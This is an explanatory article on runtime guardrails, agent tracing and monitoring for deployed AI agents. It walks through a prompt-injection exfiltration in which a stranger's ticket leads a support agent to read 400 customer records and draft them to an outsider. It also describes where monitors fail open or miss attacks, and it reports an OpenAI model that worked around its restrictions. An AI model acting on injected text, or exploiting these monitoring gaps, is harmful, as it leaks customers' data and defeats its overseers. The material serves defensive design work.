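# Runtime guardrails and activity tracing for deployed AI systems

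## What are runtime guardrails and activity traces?

Runtime guardrails and activity traces are two ways to supervise a deployed AI system. A runtime guardrail checks an input, output or action while the system runs, and can allow it, change it, hold it for a person or block it. An activity trace is the linked record of the steps in one run of the system, from the request that started it to the last thing the system did. Both ideas were used in other software before AI. Firewalls have blocked forbidden network connections for decades, and engineers of large websites have long followed single requests through dozens of services to find the slow one. Guardrails and traces are now also applied to AI software that chooses its own next step, often after reading text written by a stranger.

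An agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as looking up a customer or sending an email. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and includes the result in the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call. Because ordinary code carries out each request, other code can intervene before the function runs.

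That other code may run in the harness or in a gateway, a server through which a company routes its model or tool traffic to check and log it. Tools often run on separate servers, which the harness reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A gateway can also sit between the harness and those servers.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer support tickets. The agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, but it may send a customer's record only to that customer or to staff. Anyone can write a ticket, and a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Prompt injection is text in that material, such as a ticket, web page or document, that the system wrongly follows as an instruction. Whoever wrote the text can then use the permissions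 the company gave the agent.

### The four parts of a guardrail

A guardrail consists of a detector, a threshold, an action and a behaviour on failure. It works at an enforcement point, the place in the system that an action must pass through to be checked. Descriptions of guardrails tend to focus on the detector, but the other parts affect the outcome just as much when something goes wrong.

The detector produces a finding about whatever is being inspected. It may be a fixed rule, such as checking whether the recipient is on the staff list, a classifier trained on examples, or a second language model that judges the proposed action against the company's policy. Rules are fast and predictable but catch only what somebody foresaw. A language model may recognise a customer record that the agent has paraphrased, but it is slower, costs more and is occasionally badly wrong. Since it reads much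 of the same text as the agent, a prompt injection may reach it as well.

A rule gives yes or no, but classifiers and model judges usually give a score *s*, and someone has to choose the threshold *t* at which the guardrail acts. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions with *s* ≥ *t*. Raising *t* never increases either rate, so a team that wants fewer false alarms from the same detector generally has to miss more attacks. When harmful actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged actions are harmless. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 emails, of which 10 are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 9 harmful emails and about 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads every flagged email finds a harmful one about once in 112, which makes it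 hard to keep reading carefully.

The action is what a guardrail does when a finding crosses the threshold. The simplest is to block the step. A guardrail may also change the material, for instance by redacting account numbers before an email is sent, or hold the step until a person approves it. Some guardrails only log a warning, which prevents nothing but is useful while a team tunes a new detector. The consequences of intervening depend heavily on what the harness can undo. Holding an email delays it, whereas blocking one step in the middle of a long task may leave a half-finished change in a database.

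Detectors also break, for example when a model judge times out, the staff directory does not respond, or an update corrupts the policy file. A guardrail that fails open allows the action when its check cannot finish, while one that fails closed blocks it. Failing open keeps the service running, but it lets an attacker get past the guardrail by breaking the check instead of fooling it. Failing closed turns every fault in the guardrail into a fault in the product, which an attacker can exploit to stop the product from working. A company can make this choice separately for each kind of action. While the checker is down, the support agent can keep answering questions about opening hours, but it should not email customer records.

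Neither setting helps when a detector reads only the first few thousand words of its input and returns a clean verdict on the whole. The detector has not crashed, so the rule for failures does not apply, and the unread part passes through unchecked. The guardrail has in effect failed open. Designers can prevent this by treating an incomplete check as a failed one, though they may easily overlook the problem until the agent receives a very long document.

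### How software builds a trace

Nobody can examine a guardrail's decision later unless the system records it. The basic unit of the record is the span, which describes one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a name, a start, an end, a status and a list of attributes. Every span in a run has the same trace identifier and a span identifier of its own. Each span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, which is usually the step within which it took place. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans arrive out of order and from different machines.

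When the harness calls a tool on another server, it sends the trace identifier and the current span's identifier with the request, commonly in a header format called Trace Context, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised. The receiving server opens a span, records the sender's span as its parent, and passes the trace identifier on to whatever it calls. If one server ignores the header, the later steps start a separate trace under a new identifier, and an investigator has to match the pieces by clock time and guesswork.

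Busy systems produce more spans than their owners want to pay for, so many keep only a sample. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a run's trace when the run begins. It might keep one run in a hundred at random, and it passes the decision along with the trace identifier so that every server keeps or discards the same runs. The sample is good enough for estimating average speed and cost, but not for investigations. If a single run stole data, there is a 99% chance that its trace was discarded. If the theft took five separate runs, the chance that at least one trace was kept is just under 5%, and the chance that all five were kept is about one in ten billion.

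Tail sampling waits for a run's spans to arrive, then uses their contents to decide whether to keep the run. Operators can keep every run that ended in an error or took unusually long, plus a small share of the rest. They can also combine rules, and *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a digest of tracing developments from the monitoring company Datadog, describes a new option for nesting exclusions inside combined rules. Tail sampling is better for security work, but someone must know in advance what a suspicious run looks like. A theft in which every step succeeds contains no errors, and if the tools are quick, it isn't slow either. The sampler must also hold spans in memory while it waits, and an agent that works for hours may still be running when the waiting period ends.

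### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

A trace is of little use to a program that cannot interpret its attributes. The most widely shared attribute names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that also supplies libraries for producing telemetry (all the data a running system emits about itself). The project calls these agreed names semantic conventions. Its older names cover web requests and database queries but not calls to language models. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), in April 2024 the project formed a working group for generative AI, which began with model calls and later took on agents, tool calls over MCP, content recording and answer evaluation.

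An agent that follows the conventions produces a small tree of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one from Copilot, the coding assistant in the editor VS Code. It has an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool beneath it. Other coding agents had less complete support at the time of that post. OpenAI's Codex exported log events and measurements, and Claude Code's support for traces was still in beta.

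OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes on the top span for the agent's identifier, name and version (`gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`) and for a conversation identifier (`gen_ai.conversation.id`), which lets an investigator connect messages from the same exchange. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the attributes for the steps below it. For a model call, these include the provider (`gen_ai.provider.name`), the model requested and the model that answered (`gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`), the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of input and output tokens, which are fragments of words (`gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`). The provider's name is only the recording software's best guess and may be wrong, because many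 firms offer other companies' models through the same interface.

OpenTelemetry has attributes for a tool's name and type, and for each call's identifier, arguments and result (`gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.type`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`). It ranks attributes as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. On a tool span, only the operation name is always required, while the tool's name is recommended and the arguments and result are opt-in. A developer can therefore meet every strict requirement while recording only that some tool ran and when.

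Recording the model's standing instructions and the messages to and from it is also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are size, storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. The default is to record no content. A developer can instead put the content on the spans, which suits a test environment, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. If the content is stored elsewhere, OpenTelemetry says the function that uploads it should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the text of a discarded run may remain in storage without a span that points to it.

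The default setting, which leaves out content, works for a developer diagnosing a slow response but severely limits an investigation. The trace can show that an agent sent an email and how long sending it took, but not who received it. Recording content adds the recipient, but also any passwords and personal data in the arguments and results.

Head sampling has even less information to use. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should already exist when a span opens because they can matter to the sampling decision. For a model call, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. For a tool call, the only one is the operation, although the span's name should include the tool's name. At best, a sampler can therefore distinguish reading from sending email, but not one recipient from another.

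The standard is unfinished. Datadog reported that version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions, released in June 2026, moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository so that the working group could publish at its own pace, and left deprecated stubs behind. The old page now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The deprecation applies to the old location, not to the conventions themselves. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) checked the new repository on 21 August and found that the conventions still had Development status and no official release. A listing of recent posts from OpenTelemetry (2026), which runs to mid-November, includes one about applying the conventions to new frameworks but none announcing a stable version.

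Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, libraries that emit version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep doing so unless the user asks for the newer form. Two agents in the same company may therefore describe the same kind of act in different terms. A detection rule written for one form can then miss the agent that uses the other, without producing an error. Wang advises teams to pin the version they use and to test the attributes their software emits.

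### What the standard leaves out

Spans exist only where someone has written code to produce them. Applications often run tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand where its automatic instrumentation does not reach. A gateway helps with the traffic that passes through it, but Wang points out that it does not capture an agent's planning, its local tools or the calls that bypass the gateway. The conventions for MCP provide for passing Trace Context between client and server, but not every MCP implementation has to follow them. Tracing ordinarily fails open, so the agent keeps working if the spans cannot be delivered. OpenTelemetry warns in the November listing that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting.

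Even a trace recorded with every option switched on lacks information an auditor would want early on. The software vendor TinyFish examined the conventions from an auditor's position and found that the agent attributes identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. It found no attribute for whether policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it, no event for a human approval, and nothing to bind an approval to the action it covered. The attribute tables for model calls and tool calls, as OpenTelemetry published them before the move, support these findings. If a manager at the support company spends four minutes considering a held email before clicking the button, the trace may contain a four-minute gap that looks the same as one caused by a slow server.

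The closest equivalent in the standard is the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event, which Wang describes as carrying the score, label and explanation that an outside evaluator produced. A detector's score fits there, but there is no dedicated field for the action the guardrail took in response.

Vendors have begun to fill this gap with extensions. Microsoft's edition of OpenTelemetry offers a span for guardrail checks, which Microsoft recommends placing beneath the operation it protects, using several spans when guardrails run in a chain. According to Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails*, the record can hold the names and versions of the guardrail and the policy, the decision and its reason, whether the guardrail changed the content, and a hash of the input, a short fingerprint that lets a team check later whether a given text is the one the guardrail examined. Only the decision type and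 target type are required. There is no separate field for a score, a threshold or a check that failed open, so a team that wants these must record them in the reason field or somewhere of its own choosing.

NVIDIA's guardrail library, NeMo Guardrails, also emits spans. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the default engine keeps a log during the request and reconstructs the spans from it once the request is complete. These spans can be used to investigate a request afterward, but they arrive too late for a monitoring program to stop it. Extensions like these are useful, but a search across agents from several vendors will not find approvals and refusals under a single name.

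Ordinary spans also omit much of what influenced each step, and adding more fields of the same kind will not fix this. A parent link records that one step took place within another, but not that a sentence in a ticket led the model to call a tool. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes the trace, meaning the artifacts of a run, from its execution provenance. Execution provenance is a graph whose nodes are execution steps and pieces of evidence, such as a document or a tool's output, and whose edges record how these relate to one another. The graph treats influence and support as different relations. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Ordinary spans with content recording switched on supply many of the nodes but few of the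 edges.

### A support ticket in four spans

In the support company example, a ticket arrives from outside. The agent reads one customer record, then reads 400 records, then drafts an email to an address that doesn't belong to any customer or staff member. The trace has a root span and three child spans, one for each tool call. A complete trace would also have a `chat` span before each tool call.

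| Span | Parent | Name | Recorded by default | Added when content is on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | `invoke_agent support-agent` | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier; 31 seconds | Text of the ticket |
| B | A | `execute_tool read_customers` | Tool's name, call identifier; 0.2 seconds, no error | One customer number; one record |
| C | A | `execute_tool read_customers` | Tool's name, call identifier; 1.9 seconds, no error | A search; 400 records |
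| D | A | `execute_tool draft_email` | Tool's name, call identifier; 0.1 seconds, no error | Unknown address; text of the draft |

In the default record, B and C are almost identical. C took longer, and the `chat` span after it would probably have many more input tokens because the model had 400 records to read, but these differences are only hints. The record omits the address in D, which is the most important detail in the case. A tail sampler that keeps only failed runs would also discard this run, since every step succeeded.

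When content is recorded, a person reading down the last column will be worried within seconds, but a program needs more information. Every step is within the agent's permissions. It may read records, with no stated limit on how many, and it may write email, and the draft has not yet been sent. The rule that records may go only to their own customer or to staff applies only when the email is sent. To apply it, a check needs the recipient, the text of the draft, and confirmation that the text came from the records in C. The email call's arguments include the first two, but no attribute records where the text came from, just as no attribute on A shows that a stranger wrote the ticket.

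A guardrail on outgoing email could still block the message because the address isn't in the directory of customers and staff, as long as the directory lookup works or the guardrail blocks email when the lookup fails. This check doesn't use any information about the 400 records. A person with the trace would know about them, but would have to act before the draft was sent.

| | Guardrail | Trace |
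| --- | --- | --- |
| Information available | The input, output or action at its enforcement point, plus any context the harness supplies | The instrumented steps of a run in order, with their content if the company records it |
| When it acts | Before the material or action goes further | During the run or after it, as spans arrive |
| What it can prevent | The action under check, if the detector catches it or the check fails closed | Nothing by itself; a person or program that reads it in time can stop later steps |

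## How do guardrails and traces work together?

In a combined system, a guardrail reads the earlier steps of a run before it decides on the next one, then adds its decision to the trace. The support company's guardrail could then take the 400 records into account when it checks the email. People and programs can also review stored traces, find wrong decisions and change the rules. Checking one call takes milliseconds or a few seconds, while a round of rule changes may take days or weeks.

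### One email, from request to decision

Suppose the stranger who wrote the ticket had first opened a customer account, so the address in the draft is in the company's directory. The agent has read the 400 records and now asks to send the email. The harness holds the call while it passes the function's name, the arguments and the run's trace identifier to the enforcement point and waits for a response.

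Fixed rules run first because they take almost no compute. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, a product announcement that relies on the vendor's claims, describes rules that would suit a support agent. A team can restrict an email tool's recipients and attachments and set limits on refunds, and the application receives the decision before the action runs. These rules would block an email to an address outside the directory, but this one passes because the recipient is a customer.

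The guardrail next looks up the run's history. It finds that a ticket from outside started the run and that a search returned 400 records a few seconds ago. This only works if the history, including its content, is available at that moment. The spans from NVIDIA's default engine arrive too late, so a harness that uses that engine may have to keep its own copy of the history until the run ends.

A classifier can now score the call in context. Reading many records and then sending an email is unusual for this agent, but it also happens when a manager asks for a weekly summary, so the score falls in the middle. The guardrail passes the call to a second model, which finds other customers' details in the draft and returns a verdict to block. Most calls never reach the second model. An ordinary reply about opening hours, for example, passes the rules, gets a low score and goes out.

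Designers disagree about how much of the trace the second model should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that judges the actions of the company's coding agent. This judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the judge toward a bad decision, and the tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. When its engineers restored both, the judge did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When the judge saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

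This choice prevents the judge from determining whether the agent found a value in an earlier result or made it up. That may be acceptable for a coding agent, because sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted it. In the support company, the judge would see the draft but could not compare it with the records, so it would have to guess whose details the draft contained.

A run can continue after a guardrail blocks an action. In Anthropic's design, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and may look for a safer way to do the task. The support agent might then send the customer only their own record. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead.

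Holding a call for a person to review is less safe when that person has many calls to read. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. The company also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

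These data come from the company that makes the product, and the testers were not doing work they would mind losing. A supervisor who sees two held emails a day, each with the reason attached, would probably do much better than 13.6%. The decline within a session is more useful, because it suggests that every unnecessary hold makes the next one less effective.

Finally, the guardrail adds its decision to the trace. *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*, by Bordeau, Mola and George, describes a product that records its verdicts as spans, tags them with reasons such as `data-exfiltration`, and links them to the application's ordinary traces. The support company's trace would gain a fifth span, under the root, with the verdict, the score and the version of the rules. That span should also identify the earlier spans that the guardrail relied on, so that a reviewer can see that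 the email was blocked because of the 400 records.

### How stored traces produce new rules

Wrong blocks are fairly easy to find in stored traces, since each one is recorded and often annoys a user. Missed attacks are harder to find because the trace shows only an ordinary decision to allow the call. Reviewers have to find them in other ways, such as through a complaint, a deliberate test attack or a second reading of runs that the guardrail passed.

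Companies often run a guardrail before letting it block anything. Bordeau and colleagues recommend a monitor-only period in which a team observes the verdicts, reviews the false alarms and adjusts its policies before switching on blocking. The team can learn from real traffic, but the guardrail prevents nothing during that period.

One way to find the cases a guardrail misses is to attack it deliberately. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall miss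 rate, across shared and unseen attacks, fell from 12% to 7%. The new misses are a reason to keep old attacks in the test set when the rules change.

Real failures can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that had worked around its restrictions during long tasks. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. It published no rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the result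 is encouraging but hard to compare with others. OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less.

A program can also do part of the rewriting. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, start with one broad rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out, and a general instruction for the model that judges those actions. Another language model then receives examples of missed attacks and false alarms and proposes new rules and a new instruction. The system accepts a proposal only if it raises the score

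*J* = TPR − FPR − λ · *C*/*C*₀

where TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false-alarm rate, *C* is the average number of tokens spent on judging a run, and *C*₀ is that number under the original settings. The weight λ determines how much detection the designers will give up to save money. They set it at 0.1, so halving the cost from its original level was worth as much as five percentage points of detection.

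Over five rounds of tuning on 80 runs, the system's detection rate on those runs rose from 47.5% to 95.0%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5.0% to 7.5%. On runs from tasks not used for tuning, its detection rate was 72.8%. A company that tests a new rule only on the traces used to write it will therefore probably overestimate how well the rule works.

At the support company, a reviewer might start from the blocked email and search last month's traces for other runs that read more than 50 records and then sent mail. The search might find 30 summaries for managers and two emails that nobody can explain. The reviewer then drafts a simple rule about the order of events, which holds any outgoing email if an outside ticket started the run and the agent has read more than 20 records. Before switching the rule on, the reviewer runs it over the stored traces and counts the harmless emails it would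 have delayed. This process requires traces that include recipients and record counts, and it fails if head sampling discarded most of the runs.

Replaying a stored trace against a new rule shows what the rule would have decided, but not what the agent would have done next. A blocked agent may give up, find a safer method or try another route to the same result, so a company still has to monitor the rule for a while after it goes live.

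### Sorting calls by where their arguments came from

The judging model uses the most resources in the combined check, so recent designs try to use it sparingly. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that settles most tool calls by checking where their arguments came from. For every argument, the system records the value, its sources, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls, with an edge from each source to every later call that used something from it.

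A classifier turns this graph into 17 numbers. They include the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources, the longest chain of untrusted sources behind any value, and the number of sensitive arguments that do not appear in the user's request. The classifier then estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and checks the rest against an allowlist of values seen in earlier harmless runs. For example, a call passes this check if its recipient is on the list and came from a trusted source. If a call is still doubtful, a language model compares it with the user's request and reads short excerpts of the untrusted material.

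In the tests, one colleague's address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list of permitted addresses must either include the address and let the attack through, or exclude it and block the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry can tell the two uses apart because in the attack the address came from a tool result and the user had not asked to email anyone.

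Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on 5,380 recorded runs from seven kinds of agent, including banking, travel and shopping agents. Of these runs, 3,299 were harmless and 2,081 contained a successful prompt injection. The researchers trained the system on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out, and kept rewordings of the same task on the same side of the split. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of the harmless runs. Overall, 3.1% of its decisions went to the judging model, but for the shopping agent the share was 15%.

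The average delay was 0.073 seconds per run, against 2.40 seconds when the model judged every action. Runs that needed the model still waited about 1.2 seconds for each judgment. With carefully tuned instructions, the model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and stopped only 2.0% of harmless runs, so the layers saved time and money more than they improved accuracy. They also made the system less dependent on the wording of those instructions. With untuned instructions, the model alone caught 75.5% of attacks.

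The results were weaker on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two public test suites. The users in these tasks tend to leave details such as an account number to whatever file the agent reads, which is hard for a classifier trained on more specific requests to distinguish from an attack. Trained only on its own data set, Agent-Sentry blocked 90.9% of attacks on these suites but wrongly stopped 35.6% of harmless runs. A version with hand-built rules blocked 95.0% of attacks and wrongly stopped 20.9% of harmless runs. The paper's abstract reports 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, but those figures come from rules fitted and tested on the same runs. On runs they had not been fitted to, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

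Agent-Sentry treats the user's request as trusted, but at the support company a stranger's ticket starts the run. The company would have to treat the ticket as untrusted and compare the agent's actions with its own standing instructions. Sequeira and colleagues also argue that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, which seems too strong. If the ticket causes the agent to send records to the customer's address on file, the address and the records both come from the company's own database, and only the decision to combine them comes from the stranger. The classifier might still detect the unusual order of calls, but a reliable check would need labels showing who may see each record.

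The agent also reports some of the sources itself. Agent-Sentry checks some of them against the text of earlier tool results, which reduces the reliance on the agent's reports but doesn't remove it.

### Letting fixed rules choose what a model reads

Zhang and colleagues also use their judging model only on selected calls, but they select them with fixed rules. Some rules match on the pending action alone, such as a certain kind of shell command. Others also require an earlier step, such as sensitive data entering the run before the agent sends something out. When a rule matches, the model reads the task, the most recent steps of the run and a description of the rule, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the pending action, shuts down the agent and saves the model's explanation as an incident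 report.

The main test replayed runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks in which some simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. The test used only runs where an automatic check of the outcome agreed with a language model's reading of the run, which left 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. This removed the unclear cases, which are likely to be harder.

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Model judgments per run | Tokens per run |
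| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judges every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original broad rule and instruction | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instruction | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system cut token use by 69% and lowered detection by about nine percentage points. The original version judged almost three times as many actions but caught half as many unsafe runs, so judging more actions does not make up for poor instructions. The tuned system raised false alarms on four runs and full judging on eight, but these counts are too small to support a reliable comparison. On a separate validation set, the tuned system raised false alarms on eight of 33 safe runs (24.2%).

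Full judging caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded only by element number, so no rule could tell a harmless link from a dangerous button. In the other five, the model read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

Zhang and colleagues' detection rate also counts requests that the judging model's supplier refused to process because the trace contained harmful material. In one case, the company refused because a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted the request when the researchers removed that word. Counting refusals as detections is a sensible way to fail closed, but 14 of the 59 detections depended on a refusal alone, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%.

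They also built two small multi-agent simulations, one in which a secret key is stolen and one in which a database is destroyed. The system caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens than full judging. But the harmless runs contained little that resembled an attack, so the rules hardly ever called the model. Real support traffic would include bulk exports and legitimate deletions, so the savings would probably be smaller. The paper gives no figure for delay.

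### Screening whole runs

A check can also examine a whole run. The data company Snowflake has built a detector in which a small model screens each run and a stronger reasoning model reviews the ones it flags. Before either model reads a run, the system removes access keys and user identities. The stronger model also receives context that the trace may lack, such as a person's role and the limits of an authorised test.

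All the published results come from the company's own test. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. This shows that context can remove false alarms, but not that the detector would catch a tester who abused that authorisation.

Snowflake then examined about 12,000 runs from engineering staff and flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled a network scan. Three reasoning models also reviewed every run, including those the detector had not flagged, and people settled the disagreements. This is a good way to look for missed cases, but Snowflake does not report how many it found.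 The detector now checks about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36 a day.

| Design | Test set | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry | 5,380 replayed runs | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.073 seconds per run on average | Model judges 3.1% of decisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 149 replayed runs | 72.8% | 5.9% | Not reported | 14,600 tokens per run |
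| Snowflake | About 12,000 staff runs, company's own test | Not reported | Not reported; two of three people flagged were harmless | Not reported | Not reported |

The detection rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies tested different kinds of cases. Sequeira and colleagues tested for prompt injections that had caused a tool call. Zhang and colleagues also used runs in which the user made a harmful request or the agent was merely careless, and those runs may have no suspicious source to find.

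### Why rare events need more than one stage

More than half of the runs in the OpenAgentSafety test and nearly two fifths of those in the Agent-Sentry test were unsafe. A much smaller share of a support agent's traffic will be unsafe, so a guardrail with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms there.

If 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, a first stage with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9 harmful runs and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged run in 560 is harmful. If a second stage keeps 80% of the harmful runs it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, about 7 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones remain, or one harmful run in 15. A person could properly read the roughly 107 runs that remain, but not the 5,000 that the first stage flags.

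These rates are illustrative. The second pair applies only to runs that the first stage flagged, and it would be a mistake to use rates measured on ordinary traffic instead. Harmless runs that trigger a first alarm are the ones that look most like attacks, so the second stage will usually find them harder to clear. If *p* is the share of harmful runs, *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the detection and false-alarm rates of the first stage, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the second stage's rates on what it receives, the share of final alarms that are real is

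*p d*₁*d*₂ / (*p d*₁*d*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁*f*₂)

The detection rates also multiply, so the two stages together catch 72% of harmful runs, fewer than the first stage alone. Later stages can't catch a harmful run that the first stage let through, so designers usually set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms there.

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of its own check. The first stage, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to lean toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic data leaks, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The second set is small, but Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model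 identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The other results look worse under the same calculation. With 10 harmful runs in 100,000, Agent-Sentry's rates would give about 3,600 false alarms, and the tuned system of Zhang and colleagues about 5,900. Either number might be tolerable if a false alarm only means that the agent has to try again, but it would overwhelm a team that had to read every alarm.

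Nobody knows what share of runs are harmful at most companies, but it is probably low. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity. The monitor may have missed serious cases, so the actual number is unknown.

### What must be decided before the action

A check has to finish before the action if the company cannot undo the harm. It can finish later if the company can reverse the action or if another check can still prevent the harm. Anthropic's coding agent has to wait for the judging model before running commands that reach outside the user's project, but it can edit files inside the project without waiting because the user can review those changes through version control.

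Anthropic also exempts reading, but the support company should be more careful. Reading 400 records changes nothing in the database, but it gives the agent access to 400 customers' details. The company can exempt reading only if each way the agent could later send the data out has its own check.

| Support agent's action | When to decide | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read one customer record | Afterwards | Frequent, and later checks cover the ways out |
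| Read 400 records | Begin a review at once and let the run continue | No data has left, but the result must be ready before any email goes out |
| Draft an email | Afterwards | The company can delete a draft |
| Send customer data by email | Before | The company cannot reliably recall it |
| Pay a refund above the usual limit | Before, by a person | Money is hard to recover, and the customer can wait an hour |

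Starting the slow review when the agent reads the records also hides much of the delay, since the reviewing model can work while the agent writes its draft. A delay of 1.2 seconds hardly matters for an email, but users would notice it at every step of a live chat. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding monitor reviews a run within 30 minutes of its completion. A review at that speed can help a team contain a breach or write a better rule, but it would come too late to stop the email.

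How much harm a wrong block does depends on what happens next. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. When the agent can try another way, as in Anthropic's design, most of the blocked tasks can still finish. A system that ends the agent at the first flag would cut off about a third of all such tasks, some of them halfway through, for example after paying a refund but before updating the customer's account.

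## How are unusual data transfers detected?

In the last section, a second model stopped the support agent's email after detecting other customers' details in the draft. A company can also search an outgoing message for known content, track where its content came from, compare it with the agent's earlier transfers, or check only its destination. These methods need very different information, and an ordinary trace contains only some of it.

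| Method | What it checks | What it needs from the trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content matching | Whether the text contains known patterns, fingerprints or planted values | The text of the message, which is off by default |
| Data labels | Whether the recipient may read everything the text came from | The sources of each value and the permitted readers of each source, for which the standard has no attributes |
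| Behavioural baselines | Whether the destination, volume or order of actions differs from the agent's past | Tool names and times, plus destinations and sizes, which are usually in the opt-in arguments |
| Network limits | Whether the destination is on a list | Nothing, although the trace helps to explain a refused connection |

### Content matching and canaries

The simplest check searches outgoing text for patterns. Payment card numbers include a check digit, so a program can find them with few mistakes, but a customer's complaint history has no such pattern. A company can instead detect copies of that kind of text with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from every run of, say, eight consecutive words in its records. It computes the same codes for outgoing text and looks for matches. This method finds a copied paragraph even if the agent cut it out of a longer record, but it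 misses a paraphrase that changes one word in every eight.

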